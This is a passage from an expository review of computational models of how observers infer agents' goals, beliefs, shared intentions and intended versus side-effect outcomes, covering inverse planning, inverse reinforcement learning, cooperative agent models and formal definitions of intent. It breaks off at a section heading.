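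The movement rule predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, but it used weights fitted to people's answers, ten in the first experiment and 48 in the second. It was the worst at predicting desires. The researchers left out five of their 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have moved that way, so the results cover only how people interpret rational behaviour. Although the full model's judgements resemble people's, Baker and colleagues don't claim that people consider every combination of belief and desire at once. People could instead guess an agent's desires first and then use them to work out its beliefs.

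### Simple and overarching intentions

If someone reaches for a bottle, an observer can tell that she intends to grasp it, but not whether she is thirsty or clearing the table. Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011), in *What Are They Up To?*, call the first kind of intention basic and the second superordinate. They predicted that people would rely more on prior expectations when judging superordinate intentions, because the same movement is consistent with more superordinate intentions than basic ones.

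In each of four experiments, 30 people watched videos that stopped before the last movement was complete, then pressed a key to identify that movement. One experiment showed a hand lifting, turning or moving an object. In another, three such actions built one of three shapes, so knowing which shape the actor was building helped people identify the last action. The other two showed a game between two players, in which the second player could cooperate with the first or refuse.

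The experiments created expectations by making one action or shape more common than the others. In the games, the second player usually repaid cooperation with cooperation and refusal with refusal. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers for expected intentions, then for unexpected ones.

| Intention | Shortest clips | Medium clips | Longest clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 57 / 38 | 69 / 62 | 96 / 91 |
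| Superordinate | 65 / 41 | 78 / 62 | 99 / 93 |
| Basic, in a game | 65 / 42 | 75 / 66 | 96 / 87 |
| Superordinate, in a game | 64 / 36 | 76 / 56 | 97 / 80 |

People relied most on their expectations when they had seen the least of an action, as Bayes' rule predicts. They also relied on them more when judging superordinate intentions than basic ones, and more in games than outside them. With the longest clips, people judging basic intentions outside a game hardly relied on expectations, but people judging superordinate intentions in a game were still 17 percentage points less accurate when the player did something unexpected. However, participants always reported a movement, so the experiments measured their understanding of the superordinate intention only indirectly. Building a meaningless shape is also very different from an everyday task such as clearing a table.

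Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2017), in *Neural coding of prior expectations in hierarchical intention inference*, replicated the main findings with people in a brain scanner. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex reflected how people balanced expectations against what they saw. When the intention was superordinate or social, this activity correlated more strongly with activity in the temporo-parietal junction, another region involved in thinking about other minds. The researchers suggest that the prefrontal region controls how much the temporo-parietal junction relies on visual evidence, but the correlation doesn't show which region influences the other.

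### Whether an adviser means to help

Some intentions have to be inferred from a long series of actions and may change along the way. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) studied this with a two-player game in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*. One player predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green, using a pie chart that showed the true odds. The other, an adviser, received a better clue, which was right 80 per cent of the time, and recommended a colour by holding up a blue or green card.

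The player earned bonuses for finishing with more than 65 or 115 points. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished with 35 to 50 points, and a smaller one for 95 to 110. He therefore had reason to help at first, to mislead once the player reached 35, and to help again if the player got past 50. Players knew that the adviser had his own incentives, but not what they were.

Sixteen pairs of men played 192 rounds, and the researchers compared 12 models of the players. The simplest models adjusted their trust in the advice by a fixed fraction of each error, as the model-free learner does with rewards. The best-fitting model also estimated how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing. When the intentions seemed unstable, it learned faster and its choices became less consistent.

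This model averages the two sources of information. Suppose that the chart gives green a 35 per cent chance, the adviser recommends green, and the player thinks the advice is 85 per cent likely to be right. Players gave the advice an average weight of 0.39, which makes the combined estimate for green

$$0.39 \times 0.85 + 0.61 \times 0.35 \approx 0.55,$$

just enough to follow the advice. In a control game, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his card from one of six decks, each of which was right either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. Here the average weight was 0.28, which would bring the estimate down to 0.49, and the player would go with the chart. Players could see which deck each card came from and could have learned to trust some decks and bet against others. Even so, they predicted only 64 per cent of the lotteries correctly, compared with 73 per cent when the adviser chose the card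 himself. People seem to make better use of advice when someone means to give it, though keeping track of six decks may also have been harder than keeping track of one man.

Four of the advisers said afterwards that they had tried to help throughout, and nine said they had switched between helping and misleading the player as their incentives changed. The other three said they had tried to confuse the player from the start, and they were the only ones to earn the largest bonus.

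The model estimates how likely the adviser is to be right, not what he wants. It therefore cannot distinguish a kind but badly informed adviser from a deliberately unhelpful one. It also leaves out reasoning about what the adviser thinks the player will do, which a player would need to foresee a switch.

### From goals to rewards

So far the observer has mostly chosen from a list of possible goals, but she might also want to know how much the agent wants each one. If the agent starts in cell 5 and goes to B, it may like B better or may go there only because B is closer. If it goes to A, two steps further away, it must like A more. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's reward must be at least $0.9/0.729 \approx 1.23$ times B's. *The naïve utility calculus* proposes that people reason about costs and rewards together in this way, and reports that a model based on this idea fits their judgements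 better than one that infers goals alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning means estimating a whole reward function from behaviour. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it in 2000, and engineers use it to train machines from demonstrations when a task is easier to show than to write down. The observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly optimal.

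Many reward functions fit any observed behaviour. If every reward is 0, for example, then every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Assuming softmax choice rules out this reward function, because an agent with no rewards would move at random. Under softmax, however, only the product $\beta Q$ affects behaviour, so an agent with rewards of 1 and $\beta = 10$ acts exactly like an agent with rewards of 10 and $\beta = 1$. An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's actions whether it cares little and chooses carefully or cares a great deal and chooses carelessly.

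Potential-based shaping makes matters worse. It changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount,

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

so even a softmax agent behaves exactly as before. An observer can predict its steps perfectly and still not know whether it gets a bonus for entering cell 3 or cares only about the coffee.

An observer can sometimes identify an agent's goal by changing the environment. An agent that wants coffee from café A and one that only wants to ring the bell on the café's door take the same steps, so even a thousand trips leave the observer's prior over the two goals unchanged. But if she disconnects the bell, one more trip may be enough to show which goal the agent has.

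### When the observer has the wrong model of the agent

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe noted in an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, that many combinations of beliefs and desires are consistent with the same behaviour. On the line, an agent that likes both cafés equally but believes A is closed has the same action values as an agent that wants only B. After two steps to the right, an observer who hasn't considered the first possibility will be 95 per cent sure that the agent wants B and not A, and more steps will make her surer.

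Limited planning can be just as misleading. Suppose the agent likes A twice as much as B but can look only two steps ahead. From cell 5 it sees B but not A, so it goes to B. A full planner with the same preferences would go to A, which is worth 1.46 compared with 0.9 for B. An observer who assumes the agent is a full planner will conclude that A is worth at most 1.23 times as much as B. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't correct this, because softmax treats mistakes as random, whereas this agent makes the same one every time.

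An agent acting from habit may not want the outcome. If a model-free learner keeps heading for A after the coffee there has made it ill, the observer will still be 95 per cent sure that A is its goal after seeing it take two steps to the left. She could add habit to her list of explanations, but if the habit and the goal predict the same steps, she can't tell them apart by watching. She would need a devaluation test, which makes the outcome less desirable and checks whether the agent still pursues it.

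Commitment causes a similar error. Suppose an observer of the first restaurant experiment saw only the part of each trip after the planned push and assumed the players were maximising reward. She would conclude that most of them preferred the food at the more distant restaurant, when they had chosen that restaurant before the push. To avoid this error, she needs a model of the agent in which a goal can persist for reasons other than its current value.

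## Modelling shared goals and cooperation

An observer who joins in has a harder problem than one who only watches. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet for coffee but forgot to say where, and each is three steps from café A and three steps from café B. Each gets a reward of 1, discounted to 0.81, only if both go to the same café. If one friend thinks the other will go to A with probability 0.6, going to A is worth $0.6 \times 0.81 = 0.486$ to her and going to B is worth 0.324, so she should choose A. But his choice depends on where he expects her to go, so her estimate of 0.6 depends on what she thinks he expects.

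Modellers describe such problems with a multi-agent MDP, in which the next state and the rewards depend on what all the agents do. Neither friend can work out the value of a step without knowing the other's policy. Both going to A and both going to B are stable outcomes, since neither friend would gain by switching alone, and the two outcomes are equally rewarding. If walking reduces the reward at all, both staying at home is stable too. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016) point out in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* that a rational agent will generally intend to coordinate only if it believes that the others intend to as well.

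### Bratman and Gilbert on acting together

Bratman explained shared intention in terms of individual intentions. People share an intention when each intends that they do something together, their plans for doing it mesh, and all of this is common knowledge between them. His example is two people painting a house. If Alice plans to paint it red and Bill plans to paint it blue, their plans conflict. If Alice wants cheap paint and Bill wants paint from a particular shop, their plans differ but still mesh if the shop sells cheap paint.

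The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from joint commitment. When two people go for a walk together, each has shown a readiness to be committed with the other to "espousing a goal as a body". According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Gilbert contrasts this with a personal commitment, which one person makes alone. Because of this difference, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, no member can cancel a joint commitment alone, and each is entitled to demand that the others continue.

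The two accounts differ when one walker turns off down a side street without a word. On Gilbert's account, she has broken an obligation that came with walking together, and her companion may rebuke her. On Bratman's, she may also have wronged him, but only because of something else, such as a promise.

It can be hard to tell from movements alone whether people share an intention. In an example from the American philosopher John Searle, people in a park run to the same shelter when it rains, and dancers make the same run as part of a performance, but only the dancers are doing something together.

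### Helping and hindering

The simplest way to connect two agents is to make one agent's reward depend on the other's. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), gave a helper $j$ the reward

$$R_j(s,a_j) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_i(s,a_i)\bigr] - c(s,a_j),$$

where the expectation is the reward that $j$ expects agent $i$ to get, $c$ is the cost of $j$'s own action, and $\rho$ is how much $j$ cares. A positive $\rho$ produces helping and a negative one produces hindering. In their maze, a move costs 1 and staying still costs 0.1. Suppose that one move would push a boulder out of $i$'s way and raise $i$'s expected reward by 0.6. With $\rho = 3$, the move gains $j$ 1.8 for an extra cost of 0.9, so $j$ helps. With $\rho = 1$ it gains only 0.6, so $j$ stays put.

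An observer can invert this planner to infer an agent's social goal from its actions, as with any other goal. Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios in which a large agent and a small one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and any boulders in the maze. At four points in each scenario, people judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one.

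The comparison model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, with weights fitted to people's answers. Overall, the two models did about equally well (correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for cues), and the cues were slightly better for the flower and tree. But inverse planning was better at telling helping from hindering (0.73 against 0.44). Pushing an agent can help or hinder it, depending on where it wants to go. The cue model also transferred badly to new scenarios. When it was fitted to scenarios without boulders, its correlation with people's judgements of scenarios with boulders was only 0.42.

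People sometimes inferred helping when the model did not. In one scenario, the large agent nudged the small one a step closer to a flower it had almost reached, then went off to the tree. People took the nudge as strong evidence of helping, while the model treated it as wasted effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with goals they think are unlikely to be achieved, and that the model can't explain this.

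The relation between the agents is also one-sided. The large agent models the small one's goals, but the small one treats the large one as moving more or less at random. The small agent can therefore receive help without sharing an intention with the large one.

### Cooperating or competing

Even if both friends cared about each other's coffee as much as their own, they would still not know which café to choose. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) therefore changed how the agents plan as well as what they value. In their games, two players move on a grid and lose 1 point for each move. A player who reaches a square of her own colour gets 10 points and ends the round, so both score only if they arrive together. In one game, both can arrive together by going round the sides, but each has a shorter route through the middle. If both go through the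 middle, they collide and only one scores.

When cooperating, an agent imagines a single group agent that controls both players and maximises

$$U_G = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_2,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the players' rewards and $w$ is the weight on player 1. This turns the game into an ordinary MDP whose actions are pairs of moves. The agent solves it and carries out its own half. When competing, it maximises its own reward on the assumption that the other player is ignoring it.

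The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer from its partner's moves whether the partner is planning cooperatively, just as an observer infers goals from actions. If the partner goes round the side, for example, the agent assigns a higher probability to cooperation. The agent can then cooperate in return.

Some cooperative plans give the group the same total reward but divide it unequally between the players. In another game, one player has to walk round the other. The one who waits earns 9 points and the one who walks earns 7. If the weight on player 1's reward, $w$, is 0.5, the group's reward is 8 whoever walks. With $w = 0.6$, it is 8.2 if player 1 waits and 7.8 if she walks, so player 2 should walk. Each player estimates $w$ from earlier rounds, so a player who keeps insisting on waiting will gradually shift the estimate in her own favour. When two plans suit both players equally, as with the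 two cafés, the model favours whichever one worked before.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the result to Bratman's meshing plans, because each agent's policy includes what the other should do, even after a collision. They call the settled patterns norms, but these only make behaviour easier to predict. A player who is used to waiting will be surprised if her partner stops walking round her, but she has no grounds for complaint in the model. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, extended this kind of inference to larger groups, where an observer must work out who is on whose team.

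### Dividing the work in a kitchen

Cooperating agents often have to decide who does what. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, studied this with simulated cooks who can't communicate. To make a salad, they must chop a tomato and some lettuce, put both on a plate and deliver it. They can divide these subtasks or work on one together. In some kitchens they have to work together, because a counter separates the cook who can reach the tomatoes from the one who can reach the knife.

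In the Bayesian Delegation model, each cook assigns a probability to every way of allocating the available subtasks. At each time step, it updates these probabilities from what everyone has just done, picks the most probable allocation and does its own part. Suppose cooks 1 and 2 are about to start chopping, and cook 2 moves towards the lettuce. Suppose also that this move has a probability of 0.8 if cook 2's job is the lettuce and 0.2 if it is the tomato.

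| Allocation | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 tomato, cook 2 lettuce | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Cook 1 lettuce, cook 2 tomato | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Both tomato | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Both lettuce | 0.2 | 0.32 |

Cook 1 now heads for the tomato, which makes the first allocation still more probable to both cooks.

Each cook infers its own job the same way it infers the others' jobs, from movements that all of them can see, without using what it privately intended a moment ago. It therefore has to observe itself to find out what it is doing, whereas Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation.

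*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports how teams performed in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Type of cook | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Subtasks completed, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% |
| Never updates its first estimate | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% |
| Starts with equal probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% |
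| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% |
| Ignores the other cooks | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% |

With two cooks, learning about the partner made little difference on average. A cook that never learned but started with sensible probabilities, favouring subtasks it could finish quickly, was only about two steps slower. Learning mattered more with three cooks and with recipes that could be done in several orders. Cooks that didn't learn could get stuck, one holding a plate and the other holding lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

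Wang and colleagues also paired each type of cook with the other types. Teams that included a Bayesian Delegation cook took 48.3 steps on average, compared with 48.8 for teams that included a cook that started with equal probabilities, a difference well within the margin of error. In a separate test, 45 people watched six scenes and judged what each cook was doing. Their answers matched Bayesian Delegation more closely than they matched any of the alternatives.

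The cooks coordinate from one subtask to the next but don't commit to each other. If a partner stops helping, a cook revises its probabilities and finds something else to do. It also can't tell when its own part of a shared subtask is done. After passing the lettuce across the counter for the other cook to chop, it should move on to the tomato, but it stays on the lettuce subtask.

### The Imagined We

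Tang and colleagues designed a model with Gilbert's theory in mind. In their task, three hunters chased one, two or four computer-controlled stags on a screen. The stags were faster than the hunters, so the hunters did best by chasing the same stag together. The team earned a point whenever any hunter touched a stag. Thirty-three students played in 11 teams, without communicating.

In the "Imagined We" model, each hunter imagines that a single agent, "We", controls all three of them. It repeats three steps:

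1. It picks a stag at random, according to its current probabilities for which one We is hunting.
2. It works out how We would chase that stag with all three bodies, and makes its own part of the movement.
3. It sees what all three hunters did and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

The "We" exists only in the hunters' imaginations, and each hunter may at first imagine a different one. Suppose there are two stags, and each hunter starts out thinking We is equally likely to be hunting either. The hunters then observe the team's movements three times, and each observation is three times as likely if We is hunting the left stag as if it is hunting the right. The probability each hunter assigns to the left stag rises to 0.75, then 0.9, then 0.96. If each hunter independently picks a stag according to these probabilities, the chance that all three pick the left one rises from 0.42 to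 0.73 to 0.90. As the hunters converge, their movements give clearer evidence of the shared target, which helps keep them on the same stag.

The hunters in the comparison model did not model a "We". They learned by trial and error, and each received the team's points. With one stag, the two models were identical, because the Imagined We used the same learned method to chase a single stag. The reward-sharing hunters were trained separately for each number of stags, but they still scored less as the number rose. The Imagined We's score did not change reliably, and people scored more with four stags than with one or two.

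Tang and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much each team concentrated on one stag. Entropy is 1 bit if a team divides its touches evenly between two stags, about 0.47 if nine touches in ten are on the same stag, and 0 if all of them are. With two stags, people were less concentrated than the Imagined We and more concentrated than the reward-sharing hunters. With four, people and the Imagined We were similar. The reward-sharing hunters were the most concentrated, so touching too many different stags can't explain their low scores with four.

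In a further test, the researchers replaced one person in each recorded hunt with a model hunter. The Imagined We's choices of stag matched the missing person's more closely. But the recorded people and stags couldn't react to the model hunter, so this tested imitation more than cooperation. A follow-up, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), put the model into live games, where it cooperated successfully with people. In one of the study's demonstration videos, a reward-sharing hunter keeps chasing a different animal from its two human partners until they split up too.

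People still hunted better than the model. They more often stayed in contact with a stag for three or more time steps, as if cornering it. Tang and colleagues suggest that people scored more with four stags because two hunters could sometimes control one stag while the third went elsewhere. The model always treats all three hunters as one team.

That assumption also limits what the model can represent about commitment. Its hunters never decide whether to join and cannot leave. When one of them chases the wrong stag, the others take this as evidence about what We wants, rather than as a failure to do its part. In Anscombe's example, a detective who lists a shopper's purchases corrects his list when it doesn't match them, and the hunters correct their idea of We in the same way. An obligation would work like the shopper's own list, so a mismatch would be a mistake in what the partner did.

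### Willed agents in a stag hunt

In game theory, a stag hunt is a choice between a small prize that anyone can get alone and a larger one that requires enough people to take part. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes an experiment in which pairs of chimpanzees had to give up raisins to try for bananas together. On almost every trial, one simply set off for the bananas and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they did significantly worse.

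Huang, Ling and colleagues, in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), examined how much such leaders help. Their "willed" agent has a target and always takes the action that it expects to leave it closest:

$$\pi_{\text{will}}(s) = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[D(s')\bigr],$$

where $D(s')$ is the distance from the next state to the target. Rewards don't appear in the rule. On the line, a willed agent with café A as its target steps left even from cell 6, however good B becomes.

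In a large population, whether agents cooperate depends on a tipping point. Suppose hunting a hare is worth 1 and hunting a stag is worth $2.5x$, where $x$ is the share of agents who hunt stags. Hunting stags is worth more only when $x$ is above 0.4. Adaptable agents switch to whichever is worth more. If 20 per cent hunt stags at first, hunting a stag is worth 0.5, so everyone gradually switches to hunting hares.

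If 45 per cent of the agents are willed stag hunters, the share hunting stag can't fall below that level. Hunting stag is then worth at least 1.125, so all the adaptable agents join and the failed outcome no longer exists. If only 10 per cent are willed, the failed outcome remains. When the share hunting stag starts at 20 per cent, the adaptable agents still leave, and the willed ones are left with 0.25 each.

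Even 10 per cent can help if people sometimes change their behaviour at random, because chance has to carry the population from 10 to 40 per cent instead of from 0. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the average wait is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\int_{n}^{0.4} (2.5x - 1)\,dx\right),$$

where $n$ is the share of willed stag hunters and $\sigma$ measures the randomness. The integral is −0.2 for $n = 0$ and about −0.11 for $n = 0.1$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the wait is nearly six times shorter.

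Willed cooperators can't bring about cooperation in every kind of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always yields a higher reward, the adaptable agents all defect and exploit the willed cooperators.

Huang and colleagues then simulated 20 agents on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hares and three stags. A hare was worth 1, and each hunter's share of a stag was worth 5, no matter how many hunters were needed to catch it. The other agents inferred everyone's targets from their movements, simulated possible futures and chose the prey with the highest expected reward.

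| Hunters needed for a stag | Effect of adding willed stag hunters |
|---|---|
| 2 | Lowers the group's payoff |
| 3–4 | A few raise it, too many lower it |
| 5–6 | Raises it steadily |
| 7 or more | A few make no difference; improvement requires a large number |

A calculating hunter gives up easily when a stag requires many partners. If it needs four others and thinks each will come with probability 0.6, the stag's expected value is $0.6^4 \times 5 \approx 0.65$, less than a hare. If two of the four are certain to come, the expected value rises to $0.6^2 \times 5 = 1.8$, and the hunter should join them. When only one partner is needed, the expected value is already 3, so the hunter would go even if nobody were certain to come. In that case the willed agents' inflexibility does more harm than good, for instance when they keep walking towards a stag that others are about to catch.

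Temporary commitment often worked better than permanent commitment. In episodes of ten steps, groups that needed three to seven hunters did best when everyone pursued stags for about half the time and then began to calculate. The best mixtures of agents found in a search usually included some with stronger wills than others, and the strongest-willed usually earned less than the weakest-willed.

Agents that chose their own target at the start and never reconsidered also did well when stags were valuable. With a stag reward of 50, they scored 0.782 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.716 for agents that calculated at every step. But with a reward of 10, they scored 0.510 compared with 0.607, so never reconsidering is not always better, even in this game.

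### When a partner walks away

If two hunters are chasing a stag together and one leaves to chase a hare, the models make different predictions about the hunter who stays.

| Model | What the remaining hunter does |
|---|---|
| Helping | Helps the partner catch the hare, if it cares enough |
| Cooperate or compete | Suspects that the partner is competing, and may stop cooperating |
| Bayesian Delegation | Works out a new division of the work |
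| Imagined We | Starts to think that We may want the hare |
| Willed agent | Keeps chasing the stag |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model comes closest to representing a complaint, but its agent would react the same way to a stranger who had never agreed to anything. The willed agent is reliable, but it has no commitment to its partner and would carry on even if the partner asked it to stop. None of the models captures obligation to a partner, though all except one-sided helping capture some part of coordination, and the group planner also captures some of Bratman's meshing plans.

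Many other animals hunt cooperatively, as *Cooperation cognition and the elusive role of joint agency* points out, so successful hunting can't settle whether people feel such an obligation. Interruptions provide better evidence. Tang and colleagues cite experiments in which children as young as 18 months tried to bring back an adult who had stopped playing, while chimpanzees raised by humans carried on alone. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* lists signalling on entering or leaving an activity as another possible sign of joint commitment. According to *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, researchers still disagree about joint commitment in other apes. Even in people, trying to bring a partner back might only mean that the game needs two players. A better test would compare reactions to a partner who asks before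 leaving and one who leaves without a word, with the remaining player losing equally in both cases.

To pass that test, a model would need to keep track of whether the agents had committed and whether each had released the other. A reward machine could do this by moving to a "committed" state when both agents show they are ready, and leaving it only when both agree. Levesque and colleagues proposed part of this in their account of joint goals, in which an agent that privately decides the goal is impossible must try to tell its partner before dropping it.

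A modeller could penalise an agent for leaving a joint activity without its partner's release. People who persisted more when a stranger was in the room behaved as if they faced a similar penalty, though they had made no agreement. But a penalty only reduces the reward for leaving and doesn't represent an obligation to stay. An agent that gains more than the penalty by leaving will leave, with no further consequence in the model. On Gilbert's account, its partner would still be entitled to object.

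## Telling intended outcomes from side effects

A hunter who leaves to chase a hare may ruin her partner's hunt without intending to, even if she foresees it. Similarly, an agent on the line may wake a sleeping dog on its way to café A without intending to. To blame or excuse such an agent, an observer has to separate the outcomes it acted to bring about from those it merely caused.

### Means and side effects on the trolley tracks

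Philosophers and psychologists often study this distinction with trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will hit one man instead. In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five, so the trolley would still hit them if hitting the man didn't stop it. One man dies and five people live in both versions, but people find throwing the switch less acceptable in the loop version, where hitting the man is the means of saving the others. *MoCa* (2023), which compares language models' moral judgements with people's, describes a general pattern in which people tolerate harm more as a side effect than as a means.

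*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses influence diagrams to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. An influence diagram is a network whose nodes are decisions, states of the world and sources of utility, with arrows from causes to effects. The model finds the agent's best policy, then removes nodes from the diagram and finds the best policy again. The agent intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a smallest set of nodes whose removal would change what the agent does.

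Suppose that saving the five is worth 5 to her, the man's death is worth −1, and the effort of throwing the switch is worth −0.1. Throwing the switch is then worth 3.9 in total, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the modeller removes the man from the diagram, throwing the switch is worth 4.9 and she still does it, so his death is a side effect. If the modeller removes the five instead, throwing the switch is worth −1.1 and she leaves it alone, so she intended to save them.

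In the loop case, her policy would change if the trolley didn't hit the man, because the trolley would no longer stop, but it would stay the same if he were hit and survived. Under the model, she therefore intends to hit him but not to kill him.

The model covers whole plans as well as single actions. In a third layout, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. A bystander who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but the model does not classify her as a killer, because her best policy includes throwing the second switch.

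Observers also have to infer what the bystander wants, which the model does by inverse planning. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a bystander called Hank wants as many people dead as possible. If Hank diverts the trolley from five people to one, the observer can dismiss that possibility, since a killer would have left the switch alone. If he diverts it from one person to five, a killer would certainly have done the same, while a well-meaning person would do so with probability 0.05, because of some unusual values. The probability that Hank wants people dead then rises to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05) \approx 0.69$.

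Let $h$ be the probability that Hank intended harm, and $\Delta$ the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The model predicts that the share of people who find his action permissible will be

$$\frac{0.8}{1+e^{-7(0.3-h)}} + \frac{0.2}{1+e^{-0.3\Delta}}.$$

The first term depends on his intention and has four times the weight of the second. In the example, the formula gives 0.87 for diverting the trolley from five people to one and 0.10 for diverting it from one person to five.

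Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model with 100 people online, using 11 arrangements in which one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, stood on each track. They reported only the answers about cases in which Hank threw the switch. In every arrangement, people were more likely to say that he acted to save those on the main track than that he acted to kill those on the side track. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he killed his brother. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.97, or at 0.95 when the model had only three adjustable parameters.

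This is a close fit, but all 11 arrangements used the ordinary side track, so the experiment tested how people infer a wish to kill, not whether they separate means from side effects as the model does. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge switching the trolley onto it less permissible. They left the two-switch layout for later experiments.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

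Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replaced the removal of an outcome with a guarantee. They imagine that an outcome will turn out as it would if the agent did $a$, whatever the agent actually does. If some alternative $a'$ then becomes at least as good as $a$, the agent was doing $a$ in order to affect that outcome. Formally, the agent intends to affect the variables in a set $O$ if

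$$EU(a) \le \max_{a'} EU\bigl(a' \text{ with } O \text{ fixed as it would be under } a\bigr)$$

and no smaller set has this property. $EU$ is expected utility, and $a'$ ranges over a reference set of alternatives.

They use sets because an agent can have more than one reason. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail costs him 200. Suppose the chance of jail is 10 per cent, so that planting the bomb is worth $100 - 20 = 80$. If only one of the two were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. If both were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so he wouldn't. The smallest set of outcomes that would change his decision if guaranteed therefore contains both deaths, which means he intends both. If he instead gained 100 from Rufus's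 death and nothing from Sibella's, guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough to change his decision, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the resulting outcome. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition. An agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable, considers that outcome possible, and would get at least as much utility from it as from any other possible value of the variable.

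Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the reference set of alternative actions. Suppose a philanthropist values schools and clinics equally. One programme would support five schools and four clinics, another would support two schools and five clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. The first is worth 8 and the second 6, so he chooses the first. If the five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch. When the second programme is the alternative, therefore, he intends only to support schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, guaranteeing either the schools or the clinics alone would not change his mind. Guaranteeing both would make doing nothing worth 9, more than the first programme's 8, so he intends to support both, which is the answer Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want.

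Ties cause a worse problem. On the line, going to A and going to B are both worth 0.81 from cell 4. If the reference set for an agent that goes to A contains going to B, that alternative is already as good without any guarantee. The smallest sufficient set is then empty, so by this definition the agent intends nothing. If the reference set contains only staying put, the agent intends to get the coffee. The modeller must therefore leave equally good alternatives out of the reference set.

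### Bob's garage

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on the same idea. In its main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose burning the garage costs him 2, the insurance pays 10, and he does not care about the car.

| What would happen anyway | Value of burning | Value of not burning |
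|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 8 | 0 |
| Bob gets the payment | 8 | 10 |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 8 | 0 |

If Bob were certain to get the payment with or without a fire, he would rather keep his garage, so he burned it to get the payment. If only the car were certain to be destroyed either way, he would still start the fire, so he did not burn the garage to destroy the car.

This result holds under some changes in how Bob feels about the car. If destroying it upsets him and is worth −1 to him, the fire is worth 7, while not burning is worth −1 if the car's destruction is guaranteed, so he still does not intend it. If destroying the car pleases him and is worth 1, the fire is worth 9. A guaranteed payment, worth 10, would still be enough to stop him, so the car's destruction is a welcome side effect.

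If destroying the car is worth 5 to him, the fire is worth 13. He would still set it if he were guaranteed only the payment, worth 10, or only the car's destruction, worth 5, without the fire. Guaranteeing both makes not burning worth 15, which would stop him, so he intends both. He starts to intend the car's destruction once it is worth more to him than the 2 that the fire costs, because he would then burn the garage for that alone. An observer may therefore need to know how strongly an agent wants something, and not only whether it does.

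Ward and colleagues also give a check that needs no numbers. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. When Bob is indifferent to the car, no such chain exists because the damage doesn't affect his utility. The check can only rule out intentions, since a chain also exists when Bob regrets the damage.

These definitions capture what lawyers call direct intent. Lawyers also recognise indirect or oblique intent, which covers almost certain side effects. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it may have no interest in the passengers' deaths, but the law can still treat the deaths as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that side effects always count as unintended under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They also do under Ward and colleagues' definition.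 A court that needs to include oblique intent would have to add foresight as a separate ground, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) aims to extend the definitions in this way.

### When the best outcome is not the intended one

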